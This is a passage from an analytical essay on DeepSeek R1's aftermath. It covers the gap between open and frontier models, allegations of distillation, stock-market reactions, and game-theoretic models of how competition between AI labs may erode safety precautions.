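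For each day of 2026 up to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open model then available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as level if it won in at least 5 percent of them. This test is lenient, and requiring the open model's score to be strictly higher raises the average lag from four months to six. The earlier average of three months comes from Epoch AI's October 2025 measurement, which covers two years before R1, so comparing the two averages doesn't cleanly show what changed after R1.

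The true gap may be wider. Epoch AI warns that open models do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and that leading labs don't always release their best models. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but adds that poor hosting may make open models look worse in private tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags for cyber capabilities and furniture assembly, which also suggest a wider gap.

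Amodei's prediction that only a few rich companies would be able to build good reasoning models was wrong if taken literally. Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax all released strong models after R1, so the number of companies that can build one has grown. He was closer to right about the frontier, which these companies have come close to but do not lead.

The followers also kept up without the enormous increase in computing that he expected everyone to need. Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough comparison:

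| Model | Released | Training operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | $4.0 \times 10^{24}$ | 142.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 148.2 |

In eight months, the Chinese models gained six points using less than 50% more computing. Five months after GPT-5, K2.5 came within two points of it on roughly a tenth of the computing. Reaching that level first seems to have taken far more computing than approaching it later.

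Cloutier and colleagues offer a better account, in which a leading lab opens each new era of AI with an advance that others then copy. They chose different benchmarks for each era and measured how long open models took to match the era's first closed model. For reasoning models this took eight and a half months, until R1's update of May 2025; the original R1 had not closed the gap. For agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 took 6 months to pass OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A handful of cases, measured on benchmarks the analysts chose themselves, can't establish a general rule. The analysts also admit that they prefer Fable 5 for their own work, although K3 scores higher on their tests. But if they are broadly right, what Amodei took for a single moment recurs with each new method, which is cheap to copy while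 it is new.

### Distillation

The followers may have kept up partly through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Distillation attracts new entrants because it replaces expensive trial and error with answers from an existing model. DeepSeek allowed others to distill R1, which also displayed its reasoning steps, the most useful material to train on. Most American labs try to prevent distillation of their models.

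In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. As Taboga recounts, it alleged that they had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct about 16 million exchanges with the model. It attributed about 3.4 million of these to Moonshot and said they focused on reasoning in agents, tool use and coding, the areas in which Moonshot's K3 model later had its strongest reported results. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into K3. The claims remain contested, and nobody has adjudicated them. Anthropic competes with all three companies, so independent evidence would help. Google has also complained that someone sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to find out how it works, according to Fast Company Middle East.

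If the accusations are true, distillation probably helped a good deal. *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. Epoch AI guesses from patchy evidence that distillation can reduce the computing a follower needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold.

It works less well for long tasks. Taboga gives a simple argument. Suppose that a copy departs from its teacher's behaviour with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, independently of the other steps. The probability that it departs at least once in $T$ steps is

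$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^T$$

A model with a 1 percent chance of error at each step has about a 10 percent chance of making at least one error in a task of 10 steps, and an 87 percent chance in a task of 200. A distilled model is trained on another model's outputs, which may not cover the situation it is in after a mistake. Reinforcement learning on its own attempts trains it to recover. A lab that relies on distillation can add this training, but then it needs the computing power that distillation was supposed to save.

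Distillation also depends on access to a better model, so it makes it easier to get close to the leading lab but no easier to overtake it. A leading lab can limit that access by hiding the reasoning steps, blocking suspicious accounts or keeping its best system to itself. This dependence matters for the argument about restraint, because if the leader stopped advancing, a lab that relied on distillation would soon have nothing new to copy.

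### What people believed about entry

Some people in the leading labs found little surprising in DeepSeek's results in January 2025. One researcher at an American AI company told Lovely that the results were within the range expected from ordinary progress, and another said that "nothing about it is unexpected". A few million dollars was still not enough to reach the frontier, although some outsiders thought it was. The companies that came closest over the next eighteen months had large research teams and a great deal of computing power, though much less than the leaders.

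But it was just as wrong to expect the followers to fall far behind. K3 revived the same debate in 2026. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that a gap people had estimated at six to eight months had shrunk to "a matter of weeks". Within days Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, had observed in February that every four to six months a new open model prompts talk that the gap is the smallest yet.

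Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cited Amodei's estimate that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, then noted that Moonshot's K3 rivalled the best American models only ten weeks later. K3's rank is based on general benchmarks, so it doesn't contradict his estimate. When Epoch AI measured cyber capabilities that October, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind, at the short end of his range.

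## What investors concluded

Investors responded to DeepSeek mainly by selling shares in the companies that supply AI developers with chips, data centres and electricity. On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia fell 17 percent and lost $589 billion in value, a stock-market record according to *What is China’s DeepSeek* (Rai and Purnell, 2025). The large companies that develop AI models did much better, and Meta's shares rose.

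### Who lost and who didn't

The selling went well beyond Nvidia. By mid-afternoon, according to McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, the chip company Broadcom was down more than 19 percent, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC more than 15 percent, and Oracle, one of Stargate's funders, about 15 percent. The power companies Constellation Energy and Vistra had been among the best-performing American shares of 2024 because investors expected data centres to need so much electricity. Constellation was down 20 percent and Vistra more than a quarter. The market as a whole fell far less. Hansen and Alpert (2025), in *AI Stock Rout*, put the day's loss on Morningstar's broad index of US shares at 1.45 percent.

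Taboga gives closing prices for the larger companies from Friday 24 January to Monday 27 January, which covers one day of trading. The SOX, an index of semiconductor companies, fell 9.1 percent and the Nasdaq 100 fell 3.0 percent. Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 4.2 percent and Microsoft fell 2.1 percent, while Amazon rose 0.2 percent and Meta rose 1.9 percent.

The fall in power companies' share prices is the best clue to what investors were thinking. A power company can sell electricity to any data centre, whichever lab has the best model. Investors who cut its value by a fifth must have lowered their forecasts of how much electricity data centres would need, and data centres that used less electricity would also need fewer chips. If investors had instead decided that DeepSeek would take the incumbent labs' customers, Meta and Microsoft would probably have been among the biggest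 losers. Their shares fell less early in the day, which Rai and Purnell attributed to the money that cheaper AI might save them.

Alphabet fits this explanation less well, because its shares fell by more than the Nasdaq 100 even though cheaper AI could have saved it money too. Some investors may have worried about Google's own models or its search business, but a single day's fall in the share price isn't enough to show whether they did.

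OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private companies, so they had no public share price. The listed companies Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet, which had invested in Anthropic, did, but as Taboga points out, these holdings were only one part of much larger businesses. Share prices are therefore least informative about the labs that depended most on selling the kind of model DeepSeek was giving away.

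### What an event study can establish

An event study measures how far a share price moved beyond what one would have expected without the event. In the simplest version, a researcher uses earlier data to estimate how share $i$ normally moves with the market, and subtracts the predicted return from the actual one:

$$AR_{i,t} = R_{i,t} - (\hat{\alpha}_i + \hat{\beta}_i R_{m,t})$$

Here $R_{m,t}$ is the market's return on day $t$, and $\hat{\beta}_i$ measures how strongly the share follows the market. The difference, $AR$, is the abnormal return, and its sum over several days is the cumulative abnormal return.

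Taboga didn't make this adjustment, and it can matter. If Microsoft and Meta normally rise and fall one for one with the S&P 500, which lost 1.5 percent that day, Microsoft's abnormal return was only −0.6 percent and Meta's was +3.4 percent. Nvidia's loss would still be enormous on any reasonable assumption.

The method measures what investors came to believe, whether or not they were right, which makes it useful for studying race pressure because that pressure depends on such beliefs. But it can't show why investors traded, and it depends on choosing the right date. For example, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists R1 twice in its calendar of model releases, on 20 January for the release and on 27 January for its "market recognition". A researcher who looked only at 20 January would miss the crash, but picking the 27th because shares crashed that day would mean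 selecting the date based on the outcome being studied.

A single day's prices can exaggerate what investors will conclude after more thought. The Nasdaq recovered some of its loss the next day as Nvidia rallied, according to Morningstar's *DeepSeek revelation hits US chip stocks, ASX data centres and uranium*. Adelabu (2026), in *Volatility Clustering in Semiconductor Stock Returns*, studied ten years of daily returns for Nvidia, AMD and Intel and found stronger reactions to bad AI news, such as DeepSeek's arrival, than to good news.

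### Gains for companies that use AI

If AI had become cheaper, the companies that buy it should have gained. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a preliminary paper from Singapore Management University, tested this on 3,474 listed US companies, leaving out AI developers and makers of computers and chips. Zhao counted 733 companies as exposed to generative AI because the subject came up at least once in their 2023 and 2024 earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors.

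From 21 to 28 January, the exposed companies earned abnormal returns about 1.2 percentage points higher than the others, after Zhao controlled for industry, size, profitability and other characteristics. The difference was larger among companies that were short of money and those likely to have sensitive information to protect. This fits the idea that investors valued a free model that a company can run on its own computers. Exposed companies were also more likely to discuss adopting DeepSeek or similar open models in later earnings calls, and to use DeepSeek in code they published.

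Comparing companies is more convincing than looking at a raw price change, because it cancels out news that affects all of them equally. It does not cancel out news that favours companies interested in AI, such as OpenAI's announcement of Stargate on the first day of Zhao's window. But Zhao found a similar result for 24 to 28 January alone, which excludes that announcement. Gains from a brief burst of excitement might also be expected to reverse, but these did not over the following month.

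Zhao converts the 1.2 percent into about $200 billion by applying it to the exposed companies' combined value of $16.7 trillion. The dollar figure is probably too high, because Zhao found a stronger effect among small companies, and large ones account for most of the $16.7 trillion.

Zhao reports an average abnormal return of −4.6 percent for the supply side. This is weak evidence of how investors judged the incumbent labs, because the group consists mostly of hardware companies. It combines the computer and electronics industries with seven "providers" of generative AI: Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla. Zhao had left 219 companies of these kinds out of the main sample, so the seven must have had little influence on the average. Nvidia's fall reflected its chip business, and the group does not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

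### A comparison with Kimi K3

Taboga compares the crash with the market's reaction to Moonshot's K3 in July 2026. The broad indices fell by almost exactly the same amount both times, but different companies lost value.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX chip index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
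| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI (futures) | no price | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no price | −1.8% |
| MiniMax | no price | −17.1% |
| Z.ai | no price | −35.1% |

Taboga's explanation is that investors learned different things from the two models. R1 suggested that a good model needed far less computing than they had assumed. K3 came with no such claim and was priced close to the leading American labs' models, so investors learned from it that customers had one more supplier. Z.ai and MiniMax had the worst losses because they sold similar models and had no other large business.

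The K3 episode gives a rough idea of how share prices move when investors worry about competition between labs. Alphabet and Meta fell further than Nvidia. In January 2025, by contrast, Nvidia fell four times as far as Alphabet, and Meta rose. This supports the view that investors in the earlier crash were worried about chips.

Taboga acknowledges that the comparison has serious limits. His figures are unadjusted, and other news affected both periods. Companies were reporting results in both. In July 2026, investors were also marking down chip shares more generally, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Other news may have hidden part of the reaction as easily as exaggerated it, so he warns against treating the falls even as upper limits. He chose the two windows from market commentary and calls their boundaries "somewhat arbitrary". The prices for OpenAI and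 Anthropic come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where trading may be too thin for the prices to mean much. The war and the general fall in chip shares might explain all of Nvidia's 4.6 percent fall in July, but they would hardly explain why Z.ai lost a third of its value.

### Fewer chips or more

The investors who sold Nvidia reasoned that if DeepSeek needed fewer chips, everyone else would soon need fewer too. The opposite view, that greater efficiency can increase demand, goes back to the English economist William Stanley Jevons. He observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption because they made steam power worth using for more purposes. An analyst at the bank Mizuho, quoted in Fortune (2025) the day after the crash, applied the same logic to AI, saying that lower costs could bring it to a larger market and so increase its scale.

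A little algebra shows what the two sides disagreed about. Suppose that each chip can support $g$ times as much AI use as before, that the price of using AI falls by the same factor, and that use then grows by a factor of $g^{\varepsilon}$. The exponent $\varepsilon$, the price elasticity, measures how strongly customers respond to the lower price. Demand for chips changes by a factor of

$$\frac{g^{\varepsilon}}{g} = g^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

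If efficiency improves tenfold, demand for chips doubles when $\varepsilon$ is 1.3 and halves when it is 0.7. The Jevons argument is right only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls, and nobody knew in January 2025 whether it would.

Demand for chips did not fall, so investors who sold Nvidia because they expected its sales to shrink were wrong. According to Taboga, Nvidia's revenue was $44 billion in the three months to April 2025. A year later, its quarterly revenue was $82 billion, 86 percent more. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, weekly traffic grew about 110-fold between R1's release and July 2026, from 0.53 to 58 trillion tokens. Traffic to the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI grew almost fortyfold, even though they lost most of their share.

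Taboga calls this "Jevons paradox in practice", which goes further than the evidence. Confirming the paradox would require knowing that Nvidia would have sold fewer chips if AI had stayed expensive. Its customers had good reason to buy more anyway. In Microsoft (2025), *Microsoft FY25 Second Quarter Earnings Conference Call*, finance chief Amy Hood said that demand for AI services exceeded capacity and that customers had already committed to almost $300 billion of future business. Taboga also notes that reasoning models and agents use more tokens for each task, which increases the need for chips even if prices don't change. Nvidia's revenue can also grow because it charges more per chip.

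Some analysts had been less pessimistic from the start. Morningstar kept its fair value estimate for Nvidia at $130 a share. Its strategist Brian Colello thought demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, and doubted that the leading cloud companies would pause their plans. Nvidia's later revenue supports his view, whether or not the Jevons paradox applies.

### What the companies spent

The crash put pressure on managers because some investors now suspected that the big technology companies were wasting money on chips and buildings. Fortune (2025) quoted an analyst at the research firm Emarketer who thought that DeepSeek might make Meta's spending look "bloated, not visionary". Meta and Microsoft had to answer such doubts when they reported results on 29 January, two days after the crash.

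Meta kept its plan to raise capital expenditure to between $60 and $65 billion in 2025, from $39.2 billion in 2024. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had announced the plan in the week before the crash. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Weighs In on DeepSeek and AI Spending* notes that he did so two days after the Stargate announcement. The crash therefore can't explain the increase, and a wish to keep up with OpenAI is at least as plausible a motive as concern about DeepSeek. The total is also a poor measure of Meta's part in the AI race, since its finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that most of it would go to the core business, which includes the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

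When asked about DeepSeek, Zuckerberg said it was "probably too early" to judge what it meant for spending, according to the transcript published by Steiner (2025), in *Zuckerberg says he’s focused on growing Facebook’s ‘cultural influence’*. He gave two reasons to keep building. Reasoning models give better answers when they use more computing, so a company that can afford more of it can offer a better service. Meta also has to serve billions of people, which is expensive however little it costs to train the model. He was betting that the ability to build so much would be a major advantage, though he allowed that Meta might "learn otherwise at some point".

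Microsoft also kept to its spending plans. It had spent $22.6 billion in the last quarter of 2024, and Hood expected similar amounts in each of the next two quarters. She forecast slower growth in spending for the financial year beginning in July 2025. She presented this as part of a shift from buildings, which Microsoft had been short of, to servers, and not as a response to DeepSeek. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, made a version of the Jevons argument. He said that Microsoft typically made each generation of models more than ten times cheaper to run through better software, and that when prices fall, people use more and developers write more applications. He called DeepSeek "all good news" for a company that sells computing and software.

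Both companies had reason to defend plans they had already announced, and two days was too short to redesign a data centre programme. More than half of Microsoft's cloud and AI spending in the quarter went into assets that it expected to earn money for 15 years or longer. The statements of 29 January are therefore better evidence of how managers wanted investors to see DeepSeek than of how it affected their decisions.

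Not all investors were persuaded. Microsoft's shares fell 4.2 percent the next morning. *Microsoft’s AI grew 157% year over year, but it’s not fast enough* (Bakst, 2025) linked the fall to worries about AI spending after DeepSeek. But investors had another reason to sell. The first analyst to speak on Microsoft's call complained that Azure, its cloud business, had grown only at the bottom of the company's forecast range. Hood attributed the shortfall to non-AI services and said that the AI part had done better than expected.

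### Thrift and haste

The January share prices gave managers a reason to spend less, or at least to explain their spending better, but no obvious reason to hurry by bringing a release forward or shortening a safety test. The investors who sold Nvidia may well have believed that good models had become cheap to build. But Meta's shares rose on the day of the sell-off, even though its Llama models were open-weight and so competed most directly with R1.

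Private labs may have faced a different pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade investors that their models were worth paying for, and a free rival could have made that harder. A lab in that position might well hurry to prove it was still ahead. These labs had no public share price that could reflect this pressure, so any evidence has to come from what they said and did.

Managers who defended their spending sometimes cited DeepSeek as a reason to compete. The crash had left investors asking whether Meta was spending too much. Zuckerberg answered in part by arguing that the world would settle on one standard for open-source AI and that, for America's national advantage, it was important "that it's an American standard". He said the recent news had only strengthened Meta's conviction that it should pursue this. He also expected Meta to adopt some of DeepSeek's advances, just as it would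 learn from any other company's.

Spending kept growing long after the alarm had passed. In January 2026, Meta planned to spend up to $135 billion that year, more than twice the top of its range for 2025. *Meta beats on Q4 revenue* (Goldman, 2026) described the company as racing to catch up with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all American companies. Microsoft's investors still wanted reassurance, and CRN's *Microsoft Q2 Earnings* reported that Nadella was again defending the company's capital expenditure, as he had a year earlier, in the week of the crash.

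## How a closer rival changes a lab's incentives

Race pressure is the incentive to move sooner or take less care because a developer believes that a rival is close. In January 2025, managers at OpenAI or Anthropic could feel this pressure just from thinking that DeepSeek might overtake them, even without a falling share price.

Ordinary competition can do some good. A lab that loses customers to a cheap model can cut its prices or make its models more reliable. It may even make them safer, if customers can recognise safety and will pay for it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of drug companies, which also hurry to reach the market but rarely compete by neglecting safety. Regulators demand extensive tests before a drug goes on sale, injured patients can sue, and doctors prefer medicines with a good record. These constraints are much weaker for AI developers, and their customers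 can judge a model's speed and skill far more easily than its safety.

Without such constraints, competitors can end up taking risks that none of them wants. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites an older description of this as a collective action problem, in which all the developers would be better off cooperating but each believes it gains by defecting.

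### A simple model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the problem as a simple game in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

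A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$ the team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In its Charter, which Felstead quotes, OpenAI promises something close to zero enmity in one case. If a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI says it will stop competing with that project and help it.

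Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the follower can overtake only by choosing less than $s - \Delta$, so its expected payoff from winning is at most $s - \Delta$. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability $s$, and the follower expects $(1-e)s$. It has no reason to overtake as long as

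$$(1-e)s \geq s - \Delta, \quad \text{which means} \quad s \leq \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, capped at 1, where $\Delta$ is how far ahead it is and $e$ is how much the follower would hate to lose.

In the model, a lead of 0.4 equals two fifths of what a team would gain by dropping every precaution. With enmity at 0.5, that lead gives a safety level of 0.8 and a 20 percent risk of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent. These numbers only illustrate how the model works and don't measure the real danger from any lab.

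### When the leader is wrong about its lead

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that when teams have information about each other's capabilities, that information is correct. But the leader acts on the lead it believes it has, so a false belief is enough to change the risk. In the table, enmity stays at 0.5 and the follower always knows the true size of the lead.

| True lead | Lead the leader believes in | Leader's safety | Winner | Risk of disaster |
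|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Leader | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Leader | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Leader | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Follower | about 30% |

The third row is the relevant case for DeepSeek. The leader is comfortably ahead but believes the rival is close, so it gives up three quarters of its safety. It gains nothing by doing so, because the rival could not have overtaken it even by dropping every precaution.

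If the leader makes the opposite mistake and underestimates the follower, it loses the race, but disaster becomes less likely. In the last row, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.7, because the complacent leader is still being careful. The leader also does better than if it had known how close the follower was. It gets half the value of a success that is about 70 percent likely, or 0.35, compared with 0.2 for winning recklessly.

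The United States made a mistake like the one in the third row during the Cold War. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recount in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force concluded that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. By 1961, when the Americans learned that they had been wrong, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had 4. The build-up continued even after the mistake was corrected, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The parallel is loose because the Americans thought they were behind, while most people in January 2025 thought that American labs were still narrowly in front.

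### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens with more than two teams, and with teams that know less. They drew each team's capability at random from between 0 and $\mu$. A high $\mu$ means that skill counts for a lot compared with recklessness. If none of the $n$ teams knows any capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of $\mu/(en)$, up to a maximum of 1. There are separate formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Here is the risk of disaster they give for two sets of values:

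| What each team knows | 2 teams, $\mu = 0.5$, $e = 0.5$ | 5 teams, same values | 2 teams, $\mu = 2$, $e = 1$ | 5 teams, same values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 78% | 86% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams mean more danger in every row, but they can reduce it at higher values of $\mu$. If teams know only their own capability, with $\mu = 5$ and $e = 0.5$, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom beats four others. In a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting an industry's resources among more firms also shifts them towards speed.

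Surprisingly, every column shows the least danger when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team in that position can't tell whether taking a little more risk would win it the race or only endanger a victory it would have had anyway. Once it learns that it is weak, or that a rival is close, it has a reason to take the risk. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on $\mu$ and on how hostile they are to each other.

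### Why a close race can be safer

In Armstrong and colleagues' game, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed this by giving team $i$, with score $k_i$, a probability of winning of

$$\frac{e^{m k_i}}{e^{m k_i} + e^{m k_j}}$$

Here $e$ is the mathematical constant, and $m$ measures how decisive the race is. A team whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52 percent of the time if $m$ is 1 and 99 percent of the time if $m$ is 50. As $m$ grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches $\Delta/e$, the earlier result.

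When luck matters more, teams gain less by cutting corners, and the effect of information can reverse. If teams can see each other's capabilities, they take fewer risks when they are far apart and more when they are close. The added risk among close teams outweighs the caution among distant ones only in very decisive races. In a high-enmity example plotted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, open information was safer than private information until decisiveness, $m$, reached about 6. A public demonstration like R1 could therefore have made the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much a small lead is worth.

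Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found cases in which a race is safer when the rivals are tied than when one is ahead. Their game has many rounds, and in each one a country can deploy a risky technology or wait until it understands it better. A country that falls behind has only crude knowledge of the technology, so deploying it is dangerous. If the country catches up, it can get the same performance more safely. In one set of the paper's examples, the risk of causing a disaster with each attempt drops from 11 to 1 percent.

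Catching up makes the race safer if the country behind was desperate enough to deploy its weaker technology. This happens when enmity is high and that technology has a fair chance of winning. If enmity is moderate or the technology is poor, the country behind prefers to wait, so catching up raises the risk.

The two results differ because the models make different assumptions about catching up. Armstrong and colleagues keep capability fixed and let only the winner cause a disaster, so a follower affects the risk only by changing how the leader behaves. Stafford and colleagues let the follower cause a disaster itself, and they assume that it learns to be safer as it becomes more capable. That assumption is doubtful for DeepSeek, whose own researchers rated R1's safety as only moderate. A developer that learns from published methods or another model's outputs may become more capable without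 learning how to make its models safer.

The number of developers who can do harm also matters. When Emery-Xu and colleagues modeled a race in which the loser's precautions also affect the outcome, both sides took less care, because each bore the full burden of its own precautions but shared the benefit with its rival. Several labs now release powerful models, so this version is more realistic than one in which only the winner's choices count.

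### When a leader can afford to slow down

In the models discussed so far, every team had to choose its precautions without being able to make a deal. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that continuously adjust their speed while watching each other. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate $g$, slower than the companies' top speed of 1. When the best AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company can keep racing or pace itself so that its AI never gets ahead of safety knowledge.

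The outcome depends on the level of that shared risk, $\lambda$. It also depends on how strongly a company's own progress raises its profits ($\alpha$) and how strongly its rival's progress lowers them ($\beta$):

- If $\lambda$ is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, lasting restraint is impossible, because either company would gain by racing.
- If $\lambda$ is between that value and $(1-g)\alpha$, the companies may settle into racing or into pacing.
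- If $\lambda$ is above $(1-g)\alpha$, they can sustain pacing, and racing all the time no longer pays.

One of their examples has $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, so the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. A risk of 0.9 falls between them, where both outcomes are possible. Measured against their initial profits, two companies that start level would each get 0.4 from pacing together and about 0.345 from racing, so both prefer to pace. But a company with a small lead gets 0.340 if it slows down and its rival never does, slightly less than the 0.345 it gets by racing. In this middle range, a leader's willingness to wait depends on whether it expects the other company to slow down after catching up.

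R1 could therefore also weaken restraint in another way. A leading lab that had hoped to slow down together with its known competitors might look at DeepSeek and conclude that somebody would always keep going. Racing would then be rational for that lab even if DeepSeek was too far behind to win soon.

Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build up a lead before its rival notices. In their game, a company that sees its rival slow down can slow down too, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' game, a team can use what it learns about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up.

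### People in an artificial race

These models assume that decision-makers calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave by having them race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also increased the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

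The experiment did not confirm the predictions Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent were no more careful than those facing 60 percent, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Looking through the data afterwards, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so.

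They also found that players who were further ahead took fewer risks, at least when both had just played safe. This fits the formula $\Delta/e$, but the evidence is thin. The effect was barely significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113), so the paper's title is too confident. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment doesn't show how people act when their recklessness endangers everyone.

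### What R1 should have changed

Under the first model, R1 could have increased the pressure to race by making the lead look smaller. But the lab researchers who spoke to Lovely were not very surprised by DeepSeek's results. Investors and officials probably changed their view of the lead the most. They don't decide how long a lab tests its models, but they can press the people who do.

When capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on how close its nearest rival is, and OpenAI already had Google and Anthropic as rivals. If either was closer than DeepSeek, DeepSeek's arrival did not change OpenAI's incentives. Any number of newcomers could also arrive without changing them, if they can copy last year's models but can't threaten to finish first.

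This objection can be answered if rivals differ in enmity. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but if it varies, the leader has to keep its safety below $\Delta/e$ for each rival. For example, an American rival that is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.125 would limit the leader's safety to 0.8, while a Chinese rival that is 0.2 behind with an enmity of 0.8 would limit it to 0.25. So DeepSeek could have mattered more than a closer American competitor if the leading labs believed that China would take much greater risks to avoid losing.

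R1 may also have reduced the pressure to race by showing how quickly others can copy a breakthrough. If first place lasts only a few months, a lab loses less by coming second, which in the model means lower enmity. If the lead falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.125, the leader's safety stays at 0.8. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a two-country game in which the size of the prize has a similar effect. The loser of a safe race gets $1 - W$, where $W$ is the winner's advantage, and a country that races has a safety level of 0.85. If a disaster is worth nothing, racing can bring at most 0.85, so neither country would break a joint moratorium when $W$ is below 0.15. People who expect one breakthrough to give its owner lasting dominance would put $W$ much higher and would find R1 more alarming.

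The argument that R1 sped up the race therefore needs evidence of what people did. If it is right, four things should have happened after January 2025:

| Prediction | What would support it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier releases | A lab brings a launch forward from a date it had set before R1 | The model was ready anyway |
| Less testing | A lab spends less time on safety tests, or skips some of them | Testers have become faster |
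| More competitive policy language | Officials cite DeepSeek as a reason to put speed before caution | A new administration already held this view |
| Less willingness to pause | A lab weakens a promise to stop, and points to rivals | The promise was impractical, or the lab never meant to keep it |

The second prediction bears most directly on safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that racing should reduce testing because developers spend less time at each level of capability, which gives safety researchers less time to study it, and because competition draws people and computing power away from safety research. An earlier release is weaker evidence that a lab has cut back on safety, since a lab with better engineers, and so a higher $c$ in the model, can finish sooner without giving up any safety.

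Timing can help separate R1's influence from other causes. A change that began before 20 January 2025 can't be a response to R1, although DeepSeek's earlier models might have contributed to it. If R1 mattered, OpenAI should have reacted more than the other labs, since R1 came closest to its product. And if the pressure came from the mistaken belief that a frontier model cost only $5.6 million, it should have eased as people learned what that figure left out, unless the race was by then sustaining itself, as happened with the missiles.

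## Whether the labs released models sooner

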